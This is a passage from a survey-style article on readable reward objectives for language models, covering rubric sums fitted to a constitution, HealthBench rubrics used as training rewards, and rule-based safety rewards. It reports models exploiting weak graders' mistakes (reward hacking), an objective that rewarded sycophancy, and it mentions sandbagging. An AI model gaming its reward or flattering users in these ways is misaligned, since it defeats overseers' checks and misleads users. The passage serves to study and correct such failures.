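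Go and colleagues also tested the weighted sum and the conventional model by picking the best answer from larger and larger sets. They used a separate reward model, trained on larger and more varied data, as a proxy for true quality. As the sets grew, the average scores from the sum and the proxy rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.67 for the conventional model. On a second dataset, the correlation was 0.93 for the sum and 0.06 for the conventional model.

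Later, *QA-LIGN* (2025) used a checklist that a language model drafted from constitutional principles, with weights that developers could change without retraining a reward model. Gaebler and colleagues start from a much longer list, meant to cover everything in the constitution, and fit its weights instead of setting them by hand.

### From a document to 329 items

Claude Opus 4.7 divided the constitution into sections, and separate agents listed the desirable and undesirable behaviours described in each one. For each behaviour they wrote an item with a definition, a scale, a quotation from the constitution and notes for the grader. One item measures whether a model moves towards crossing one of the constitution's absolute limits when someone presents a clever argument for doing so. An answer scores 0 if the model resists the argument or nobody makes one, 1 if the model concedes in words,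 and 2 if it crosses the limit or comes close.

The researchers then revised the items over several passes to meet four requirements. One requirement, coverage, means the list includes a wide range of behaviours, not just those someone plans to adjust, because training may otherwise shift behaviours that nobody scores.

Coherence means that an item covers a single behaviour. The team replaced an item for political balance with separate items for left-leaning and right-leaning arguments, which distinguish an answer that argues both sides well from one that argues neither.

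Monotonicity means that a higher score always indicates more of the behaviour. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback are therefore separate items. On a single scale from soft to harsh, the best answer would be in the middle, and no single weight could reward it.

An item is judgeable if a grader can score it consistently from the information available, including when there is no occasion for the behaviour. The team dropped the item on deliberate underperformance because nobody can detect it in one answer without knowing what the model can do.

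GPT-5.4 mini graded the same conversations repeatedly to find unclear items. Editing agents rewrote the items with inconsistent scores and checked the revisions on other conversations. The finished list has eight families and 50 subsections, and about 60 per cent of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

The experiments used only 89 items. An item qualified if its scores varied enough in at least one of the four experimental settings. The threshold was the entropy, a measure of variation, of a yes-or-no item that comes up "yes" 10 per cent of the time:

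−0.1·log₂(0.1) − 0.9·log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

The researchers also kept every item whose weight they planned to change. Dropping the rest reduces the grading needed, and the data would provide little evidence about the weight of an item that hardly varies. But the rule also drops rare behaviours, however serious they are. It would probably have dropped the lung score's priority for children. The other 240 items effectively have a weight of zero in the trained objective.

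### Grading an answer against a fresh one

A language model grades 86 of the 89 items by reading the answer, with the help of worked examples. The other three need a comparison, because the words alone often don't show whether praise for a poem, for example, is flattery or a sincere judgment. For these, the grader rewrites the user's message without the user's opinion, gets a fresh answer from the model being graded, and judges how far the original answer differs in substance. A score of 1 means a different emphasis, 2 a changed rating, 3 a different overall verdict, and 4 that little of the fresh answer appears in the original.

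Suppose a user says she dislikes a poem and the model rates it 2 out of 5, while the fresh answer rates it 4. The model's answer has moved toward her view, so it scores on the sycophancy item. If she had said she loved the poem, the same answer would have moved away from her view and scored on an item called performative independence. The third item applies the same method to demographic details, such as a job candidate's name.

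A model can give different answers to the same question, so some of the difference between answers is due to chance. Gaebler and colleagues average this out over many comparisons. That works for estimating a weight, but an individual answer can still get a low sycophancy score by luck.

### What a fitted coefficient means

The three models were Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded and ranked the candidate answers. It ranked them with the whole constitution in its instructions, picking the best answer to a prompt, then the best of those left, and so on. The weights therefore describe how a fairly small model applies Anthropic's document, not Anthropic's own priorities or the public's.

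The reward of an answer y is a sum of its item scores s₁ to s₈₉, each multiplied by a coefficient:

r(y) = β₁·s₁(y) + β₂·s₂(y) + … + β₈₉·s₈₉(y)

The researchers fitted the coefficients with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. At each step, the probability of picking y from the answers that remain is

exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z))

where the sum runs over those remaining answers, including y. If three answers have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the model picks the first with a probability of 51 per cent and then the second with 62 per cent, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 32 per cent. The fit maximises the probability of all the recorded rankings together.

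Scores enter the sum as whole levels, and the published method mentions no standardisation, so a coefficient is the change in the log-odds of beating another answer when one item rises by a level and the other 88 stay the same. Its size alone doesn't show how much the item matters, because the scales have different lengths. A coefficient of −0.8 on an item scored from 0 to 2 can lower the sum by at most 1.6, while −0.5 on an item scored from 0 to 4 can lower it by 2.0. To compare items as decision analysts compare swings, a reviewer has to multiply each coefficient by the length of its scale. Go and colleagues standardised their scores, so their coefficients give the effect of a typical difference between answers, which is closer to an effective weight.

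Each item's curve is also a straight line. For the item on clever arguments, going from holding firm to giving ground in words lowers the score by as much as going from there to crossing an absolute limit. Few experts would weight those two steps equally. A separate coefficient for each level would fix this but would lengthen the list.

The researchers used 200 prompts from each of four settings: political questions with nine candidate answers each, harmful requests with four, feedback on writing with five, and job recommendations with two. Ranking n answers takes n − 1 real choices, so the 800 rankings contain about 3,200 choices, or 36 per coefficient. Half of these choices concern politics because the political questions have the most candidate answers.

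The team compared the fitted sums with five neural reward models, which produce scores without an explanation. On harmful requests, the sums for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as well as those models agreed with one another. For GPT-OSS the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower in the other settings. Gaebler and colleagues point out that low agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because neural reward models can reward bad behaviour.

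### Shifting political lean, and trading help against harm

To test whether changing a weight changes the model's behaviour, the researchers used the modified sum to choose the best candidate answer for each prompt in a separate training set. They then trained the model to imitate these answers and tested it on new prompts.

For politics, the modified reward was

r′ = r + (L/2)·σ·(right − left)

where "right" and "left" are an answer's scores for conservative and liberal argument, and σ is the standard deviation of the original reward among the political candidates. With L = 1, an answer that is one level higher on conservative argument and one level lower on liberal argument gains one standard deviation. The team tried values from −3 to 3, as well as infinite values, where the political scores decide first and everything else only breaks ties.

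Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the trained models' answers from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). As L increased, all three models became more conservative, including on seven groups of issues left out of training, such as abortion and guns. Their ratings covered a range similar in width to that of existing models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range.

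For the second experiment, the researchers selected harmful requests from a public dataset where people had judged the more helpful of two answers to be less safe. The other two candidate answers were a softened answer and a refusal. The researchers raised the weights on four helpfulness items, such as engagement with the user's final goals, and did not change the weights on harm. The trained models became more helpful but also more harmful, even for categories of harm left out of the training.

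This is an example of compensation, which is awkward for a constitution with absolute limits. A weighted sum enforces such a limit only if crossing it lowers the total by more than all the other terms together can raise it. Because the terms are bounded, a large enough weight can achieve this, but fitting the weights doesn't ensure that this one will be large enough.

When the team changed the political and helpfulness weights together, the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weights made some models more liberal. This was clearest in Gemma when its reward strongly favoured conservative arguments. A likely reason for the difference between the two sets of weights is that answers to a harmful request seldom differ in political argument, so the political weights rarely change which answer scores highest, while answers to a political question do differ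 in helpfulness.

The models kept their general abilities fairly well. On 200 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge, scores varied little with the weights. On 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, Gemma generally scored above its untrained version, while Qwen and GPT-OSS scored below theirs. The tests can't rule out small losses, because 200 questions leave a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points at 80 per cent accuracy. The team also trained only one model per setting, so its error bars omit the variation between training runs.

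### The reward for sycophancy in Gemma's weights

Gemma ranked the answers with access to the constitution, which discourages sycophancy. But the sycophancy item had a positive coefficient in Gemma's fitted sum, so an answer that deferred more to the user's opinion received a higher reward, all else equal. The coefficient was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

Gaebler and colleagues saw the wrong sign in the weights and corrected it by subtracting a penalty:

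r′ = r − P·σ·(sycophancy + performative independence)

An answer can score on only one of the two items, so the term in brackets is the distance from the fresh answer in either direction. Penalising only sycophancy could have rewarded contrariness.

In the test, each trained model rated the same text from 1 to 5 twice, once after a user said they liked it and once after a user said they disliked it. A larger penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for written arguments, although training used only poems and mathematical solutions. With strong penalties, it was smaller than in the existing models tested. The researchers attribute the remaining gap partly to grading error. Even an infinite penalty does not exclude a sycophantic answer if the grader has mistakenly given it a low sycophancy score.

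This is good evidence that a readable objective can expose a bad incentive and that changing the weight can fix the behaviour. For audits, though, the evidence has three limits. The penalty also helped GPT-OSS, whose coefficient already had the right sign, so the experiment doesn't show how much of Gemma's sycophancy came from the positive coefficient. The paper reports that coefficient's sign but not its size or margin of error. And the researchers had built the sycophancy item with special care and knew which sign to expect, so they didn't have to search 89 weights for an unknown fault.

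### Sign constraints and biased labels

A designer can rule out wrong signs in advance. Gaebler and colleagues fitted a second version of each sum in which desirable behaviours could not have negative coefficients and undesirable ones could not have positive coefficients, leaving only the two political items unconstrained. The constrained sums agreed with the neural reward models almost as well as the unconstrained ones, and the steering experiments had similar results. Khan and colleagues' engineers gave their learner the same kind of knowledge when they stated whether an output should be high or low.

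A sign constraint doesn't create a penalty, though. If the rankings favour sycophancy, the constrained fit will usually set its coefficient to zero, and related items can take over part of its effect. Suppose a judge's preferences follow 1.0·warmth + 0.5·sycophancy, both scores have the same spread, and their correlation is 0.6. If an ordinary linear regression omits sycophancy, the coefficient on warmth rises to 1.0 + 0.5·0.6 = 1.3. Every sign now looks right, but the objective still scores sycophantic answers higher on average because they tend to be warm.

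Leaving information out of the list can also protect an objective from biased preference labels. In the job experiment, a model chose between two jobs for a person, one in an occupation where at least 90 per cent of workers are women and one where at most 10 per cent are. The researchers changed a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice for the person's name. As the share grew, models trained with neural reward models made more stereotypical recommendations, and this carried over to film recommendations. Models trained with the weighted sums changed little, with or without sign constraints.

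No value of the demographic item's coefficient can express a preference for stereotypes, because the item measures only the distance from the answer the model would give without a name. Suppose that nameless answer recommends nursing over plumbing, and fully biased labels prefer nursing for Ashley and plumbing for Michael. The preferred answer then scores 0 for Ashley and 3 for Michael, while the rejected answer scores 3 for Ashley and 0 for Michael. The two labels push the coefficient in opposite directions by the same amount.

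The comparison still gives the sums an advantage, because the neural models learned only from 400 job preferences, while each sum learned from 200 job preferences and 600 unaltered rankings from the other settings. Biased labels therefore affected at most about 6 per cent of the choices each sum learned from, which may explain part of the difference.

An earlier study with several of the same researchers gives cleaner evidence, because both kinds of model learned from the same biased labels. To create those labels, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took admissions officers' scores for 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated them as correct, and then added points for men and subtracted points for women. One model used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a document. The other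 used 396 items that the team had developed with admissions staff.

Using the embeddings, a model could distinguish a random male applicant from a random female one 99.6 per cent of the time, and 81.3 per cent after the team removed names, pronouns and similar clues. With the 396 items, the figure was 61.7 per cent, where guessing gives 50. When men gained an average of 2.5 points and women lost as much, the embedding model ranked almost no women in the top fifth. The item-based model showed virtually no bias when the researchers changed an applicant's apparent gender.

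That protection is limited because biased labels can also distort the weight on a legitimate criterion. Isley and colleagues also tried labels that favoured graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. Degree subject was on the list of criteria, so the model learned to give it too much weight, and the quality of the admitted class fell as the advantage grew. A reviewer might well approve a positive weight on a business degree.

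### Criteria that overlap

Individual weights are hard to interpret when items measure similar things. Go and colleagues fitted their sum twice to the same preferences between answers, once with GPT-3.5 as the rater and once with the smaller Flan-T5. These are some of the coefficients:

| Feature | Rated by GPT-3.5 | Rated by Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
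| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

The weights on detail and factuality are stable, but the weight on readability changes sign, even though the preferences are the same in both columns. Readability overlaps with the criterion of being easy to understand, and the two coefficients almost cancel for Flan-T5. Someone who read only the right-hand column might conclude that people dislike readable answers.

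The last feature in the table was originally named "fail-to-consider-context", but its scale gave the highest score to answers that did consider the context. Another feature, "biased", had a positive coefficient in both versions because a score of 10 meant "not biased at all". A reviewer who saw only the names and coefficients would have wrongly flagged an error. Gaebler and colleagues avoid this problem by marking every item as a violation or a quality.

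The 89 items probably overlap more than Go's 14 features did, since one helpfulness item covers care for the user's situation and another covers the user's final goals. The data may determine only the combined weight of overlapping items, not each item's own weight, and this caution also applies to Gemma's coefficient on sycophancy. The same model both graded and ranked the answers, so the weights depend on both its preferences and how it grades.

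When designers set the weights by hand, overlap causes double counting instead. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an answer wins because its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria, although a rival explains both sides of the question. The paper uses a language model to compare the criteria in pairs, and weights are computed from these comparisons by Saaty's method, as OPTN did for lung allocation. Morton's objection to questions about importance has less force here, because each criterion is either met or not, so the swing is clear. The resulting weighted sums matched human preferences better than equally weighted sums did.

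But comparing criteria by importance doesn't remove the overlap between them. Suppose one essential criterion is twice as important as each of three others that nearly duplicate one another. The essential criterion gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.2 each, so together the near-duplicates outweigh it by 0.6 to 0.4.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, adjust for correlation between criteria by multiplying equal weights by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the criteria's covariance matrix. For three criteria with equal variance, where two have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, the weights become 0.30, 0.30 and 0.41 instead of a third each. The correlated pair's combined weight drops from 0.67 to 0.59, which reduces the double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

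In tests by Shen and colleagues, improving the list of criteria raised accuracy far more than improving the weights. GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6 per cent of the time without criteria and 42.9 per cent with criteria that a model had written without seeing any sample answers. After the team split broad criteria and removed misleading and redundant ones, accuracy was 70.0 per cent with equal weights, 72.4 per cent with weights from a language model, and 73.3 per cent with the correlation adjustment.

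### Behaviours missing from the list

Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that training can push a model towards behaviours that no item measures. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this can happen with a single correction. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with a neural reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

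Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no statistic computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases that have the same reward, correction and audit data, and differ only in the model at the start of training. The correction succeeds in some cases and backfires in others. Reading the reward's weights can't distinguish the cases either, because the reward is the same in all four. An auditor has to examine new answers from models trained with and without the correction, and measure traits besides the one the correction targets.

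Gaebler and colleagues do test new answers from their trained models, which meets part of this demand. But they report only the targeted behaviours and two ability tests. These could miss other damage, since the length penalty also did damage without changing multiple-choice accuracy. A better check would be to grade the new answers on all 89 items in their own list, or all 329, and see which scores changed besides the intended ones. Behaviours missing from the list would still need separate tests.

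Training on fixed candidates is also a weak form of optimisation. Rubric rewards are known to fail when a model searches for new answers that score well with the graders, but here the sum only chooses among two to nine ready-made answers. The scale of the reward doesn't affect which candidate wins, whereas in reinforcement learning the scale and any normalisation during training can change the result. The experiments therefore show that the weights steer a model when the options are fixed, but not that they would do so under stronger training.

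### Reviewing 89 weights

Nobody can directly weigh 89 coefficients against one another, because they form 3,916 pairs and each of the three models has its own set. However, every item except the two political ones has an expected sign, so a program can list the coefficients with unexpected signs and a reviewer can concentrate on those. This check would have flagged Gemma's sycophancy coefficient, but it would miss a coefficient with the right sign and the wrong size, such as the weight on a business degree.

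To check the sizes of the weights, a reviewer could start with the combined contribution of each of the eight families, which should be more stable than single weights when items overlap. Refitting the sum on different halves of the rankings would show which coefficients are too unstable to interpret. The reviewer could then look at pairs of answers where an item decides the winner, and ask an expert whether the right answer won. Gaebler and colleagues have published the items, grades, fitted weights and 445 trained model adapters, so outsiders could do all of this. The paper doesn't test whether a reviewer who didn't know what to look for would find a fault in the weights.

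## Doctors' rubrics as rewards for language models

Gaebler and colleagues used a language model to write criteria from Anthropic's constitution and an algorithm to fit the weights. In HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, doctors supplied both the criteria and the points. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that the test contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and that 262 physicians across 60 countries developed it. OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate finished models, but researchers soon began to use similar lists of criteria, known as rubrics, as rewards in training.

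### How HealthBench scores an answer

Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is

(points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from the medical assistant that their company sells. A clinician's haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment, and the patient's blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, −10 for never saying so, 7 for mentioning fluids, and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no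 dose and didn't say to call for help. It got 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12.

| Answer | Points | Score | Score if clipped | Score with credit for avoiding faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No call for help, fluids or dose | −10 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluids only (the assistant's answer) | −3 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fluids and dose, no call for help | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
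| Early call for help only | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Fluids and dose, late call for help | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Early call for help, fluids and dose | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two criteria about calling for help together form one term with three levels: −10 for no call, 0 for a late call and 10 for an early call. An early call therefore scores 20 points more than no call, a larger difference than fluids and dose can make combined, although no single criterion is worth more than 10 points.

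Clipping means replacing any score below 0 with 0. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure clips only the average over all conversations, so a single conversation can have a negative score. Ravichandran and colleagues instead clip the score of every answer. If a model scores −0.40 on one conversation and 0.80 on another, the official average is 0.20, but clipping each answer first raises it to 0.40, because the dangerous answer then counts no worse than a useless one. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test based on clinicians' chats, also clips only the final average, after adjusting for answer length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

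Clipping each answer's score during training removes information. The kind of reinforcement learning used here compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. If every answer scores below zero, clipping gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from that question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving credit for each fault an answer avoids and dividing by the sum of the points' absolute values. Their formula, used in the last column of the table, preserves the original ranking and keeps scores between 0 and 1 without clipping.

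### Adding up the criteria or asking a judge

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on rubrics and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Doctors wrote the test criteria, but language models wrote the training criteria, guided by a reference answer to each question. The medical training set has about 20,000 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each.

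The team compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Each criterion's weight depends only on its label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.8 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

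One training question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents, although the formula for a full correction gives 780. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and their weights add up to 5.2. An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores 4.2/5.2, or 0.81, while an answer that gives only the correct dose scores 0.19. Yet the instructions for writing the rubrics defined an essential criterion as one without which the answer is invalid. The safe dose would need a weight above 4.2 for an answer that gives only the correct dose to outscore one that meets every other criterion.

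GPT-4o-mini was the judge in every version. The science column comes from models trained on science questions and tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.082 | 30.3% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric | 0.249 | 34.1% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 0.316 | 37.8% |
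| Sum of the same four general criteria for every question | 0.247 | 34.9% |
| Explicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 0.256 | 33.3% |
| Explicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 0.298 | 30.3% |
| Implicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 0.311 | 38.6% |
| Implicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 0.319 | 36.6% |

Implicit aggregation did better in all four comparisons, by 0.055 and 0.022 on HealthBench and by 5.3 and 6.3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond scores had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points over four runs of the test, so the individual differences on that test are uncertain. The version of *Rubrics as Rewards* at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 reports that the best rubric method improved on direct ratings by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

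On these figures, using the readable sum lowered HealthBench scores by 2 to 6 points out of 100. Fixed trade-offs may account for only part of that drop, because nobody had tuned the weights, and a judge rating the whole answer can mark it down for a fault that no criterion mentions.

The judge produced the better score, but with it a reviewer can't calculate how much each criterion counts. With the sum, anyone can work out that a wrong dose loses 19 per cent of the reward, and can raise that figure by changing one number. With a judge, the reviewer has to edit answers and see how the ratings change, and the trade-offs may differ from one question to the next. The judge's ratings may also not depend on the weights. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels in another experiment with implicit aggregation, the trained model scored 0.376 instead of 0.372. A doctor who relabelled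 a criterion as essential might therefore have changed very little.

### Mistakes by the grader

Under either method, a model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same small model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of three leading models from different companies as a reference. On individual criteria, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority 83 per cent of the time in medicine and 76 per cent in science, compared with 92 per cent for the strong one.

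Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed at 15 to 21 per cent in medicine and 19 to 28 per cent in science. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

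The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Of 53,447 criteria that the graders wrongly credited, 36 per cent required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In another 35 per cent, the grader gave credit for something the answer left out or only implied, and in the remaining 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Splitting a compound criterion into parts would make it easier to grade, and Shen and colleagues raised accuracy partly by splitting broad criteria. But splitting also adds terms to the weighted sum that can be traded off against each other.

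A stronger grader is the most direct remedy, but it costs more. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* instead removes a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so the model never optimises the same rubric twice. To detect exploitation, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training grader's scores with those of a stronger grader on unfamiliar questions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require another grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main training runs, this likelihood rose and fell with the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had peaked, so it didn't indicate that training should stop.

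### Criteria that are missing or wrong

Even a perfect grader can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

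Most of the criteria rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. These carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 per cent. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the first kind to 42.5 per cent, but made no progress on the second. Listing what to include is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong. The doctors behind HealthBench did better, putting 22.5 per cent of the weight on faults. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these results are correlations, since they didn't train a model on a rubric with more penalties.

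Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested rubrics for missing criteria more directly. They took answers to medical questions, inserted one clinical error into each, left the rest unchanged and graded both versions. Scores on HealthBench and two similar tests often stayed the same, especially when the rubric's writer could not have anticipated the error. In one case, a hundredfold overdose barely changed the score. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each, and in 80 per cent of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

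The criteria that did catch errors mostly checked specific facts. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, removing those criteria from detailed rubrics raised the share of ties on the hardest pairs from 3.6 to 39 per cent. Farrow and colleagues tried adding criteria for known types of error and checking answers against retrieved sources. Both methods caught some of the missed errors but also flagged some of the original answers. Auditors can learn more by inserting errors like the overdose than by reading the rubric.

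Criteria that are outright wrong seem less common. *Position* (2026) compared HealthBench Professional's criteria with clinical guidelines, using a language model for most of the work. Of the 985 criteria about clinical matters, the guidelines supported 881, contradicted 28 and did not cover 67. For the other 9, the guidelines noted a lack of evidence or consensus.

Doctors can also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1 per cent of cases in HealthBench's data on these judgments have exactly two graders, so a majority vote can't settle most disagreements.

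Some of these faults can be fixed before training starts, as in *RubricArmor*. The paper presents this as an addition to methods like *Rubric Dropout*, which leave the rubric's own defects in place.

### What changing only the sum achieves

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much damage the sum does by keeping the same criteria and changing only how their verdicts are combined. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical rubrics and scored it in two ways on HealthBench. The coverage score uses the criteria written for each conversation. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

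Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which is that the referral must not be buried in a long text.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing changed it by about 1 point. A model can therefore raise its reward by replacing the key advice with a mention of another relevant item. An auditor could run this check on any rubric reward without judging whether each weight looks reasonable.

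The researchers then trained the model with other rewards:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Judge scores the whole rubric at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
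| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Everything in a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose three equally weighted criteria make up 30 per cent of a rubric. The model meets two easy ones 90 per cent of the time and the third, the decision about urgency, 20 per cent of the time. If the criteria are scored separately and summed, improving on any of them by ten percentage points adds 0.010 to the expected reward. If they are scored as a group and are independent, the same improvement adds 0.024 for the decision about urgency and only 0.005 for either easy criterion. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a clause that cancels the group's points for a failure such as delaying urgent care.

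The judge's single score beat the sum by 10.7 points on appropriateness and 2.8 on coverage. The coverage gap is close to the smaller gap that Gunjal and colleagues found on HealthBench, so the usual score may understate how much worse the sum does.

But the sum explains only part of the loss, since grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points. The researchers attribute the loss that remains after ProRubric to points still being added across groups. Yet in their own experiments, a model trained with a single group, which leaves nothing to add across groups, still lost 17 points. Missing criteria and grading mistakes are more likely causes. The training questions don't seem to be the cause, since a model trained to imitate the sample answers supplied with the rubrics reached 66.3.

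The harm also depends on the subject. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Language models judged all of these results, and a second judge from another company ranked the methods tested in medicine in nearly the same order.

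### OpenAI's earlier system with fitted weights

OpenAI had already combined grouped criteria with fitted weights in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The goal was a chatbot that politely refused harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Human raters without precise instructions had sometimes rewarded the wrong things. In conversations about self-harm, for example, some preferred answers that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere.

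The team wrote yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as that it apologises briefly or that it criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, so every term lies between 0 and 1. Other terms combine statements. For example, an ideal refusal declines the request without being judgmental, so its score is the probability that the answer declines multiplied by the probability that it isn't judgmental. If the answer declines with a probability of 0.9 and is judgmental with a probability of 0.2, the product is 0.9 · (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, before an adjustment that makes the classes of answer comparable. The product lets a linear formula represent an interaction that separate terms would miss.

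The total reward is

R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢ·φᵢ

where the φᵢ are between 18 and 23 such terms, depending on whether the model should comply or refuse, and R_helpful comes from a neural reward model trained on helpfulness. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the weights come from a small set of prompts with a known ideal type of response, along with good and bad answers to each. The rules determine which answers are better, much as the engineers' rules ranked past designs for Khan and colleagues.

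The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The system also needed a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6 per cent of the statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8 per cent.

A reviewer can read the rules and their weights, but not R_helpful, a neural model with no separate terms. If R_helpful scores a harmful answer 3 points above a refusal, the rules have to give the refusal an advantage of more than 3 points for it to get the higher total reward. So the reviewer can't tell from the weights alone whether they are large enough, and would have to compare total rewards on actual harmful requests.

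## Why written weights can fail to set priorities in training

A rubric or a set of rules gives every answer a total score, but a language model doesn't learn from the total directly. The training algorithm first converts the totals into signals, and in that step a term can gain or lose influence even if its weight stays the same. Researchers at NVIDIA ran into a related problem when they trained models to answer mathematics questions correctly and briefly. They halved the weight on brevity, but the answers stayed almost as short as before.

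### From scores to training signals

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question, it works as follows:

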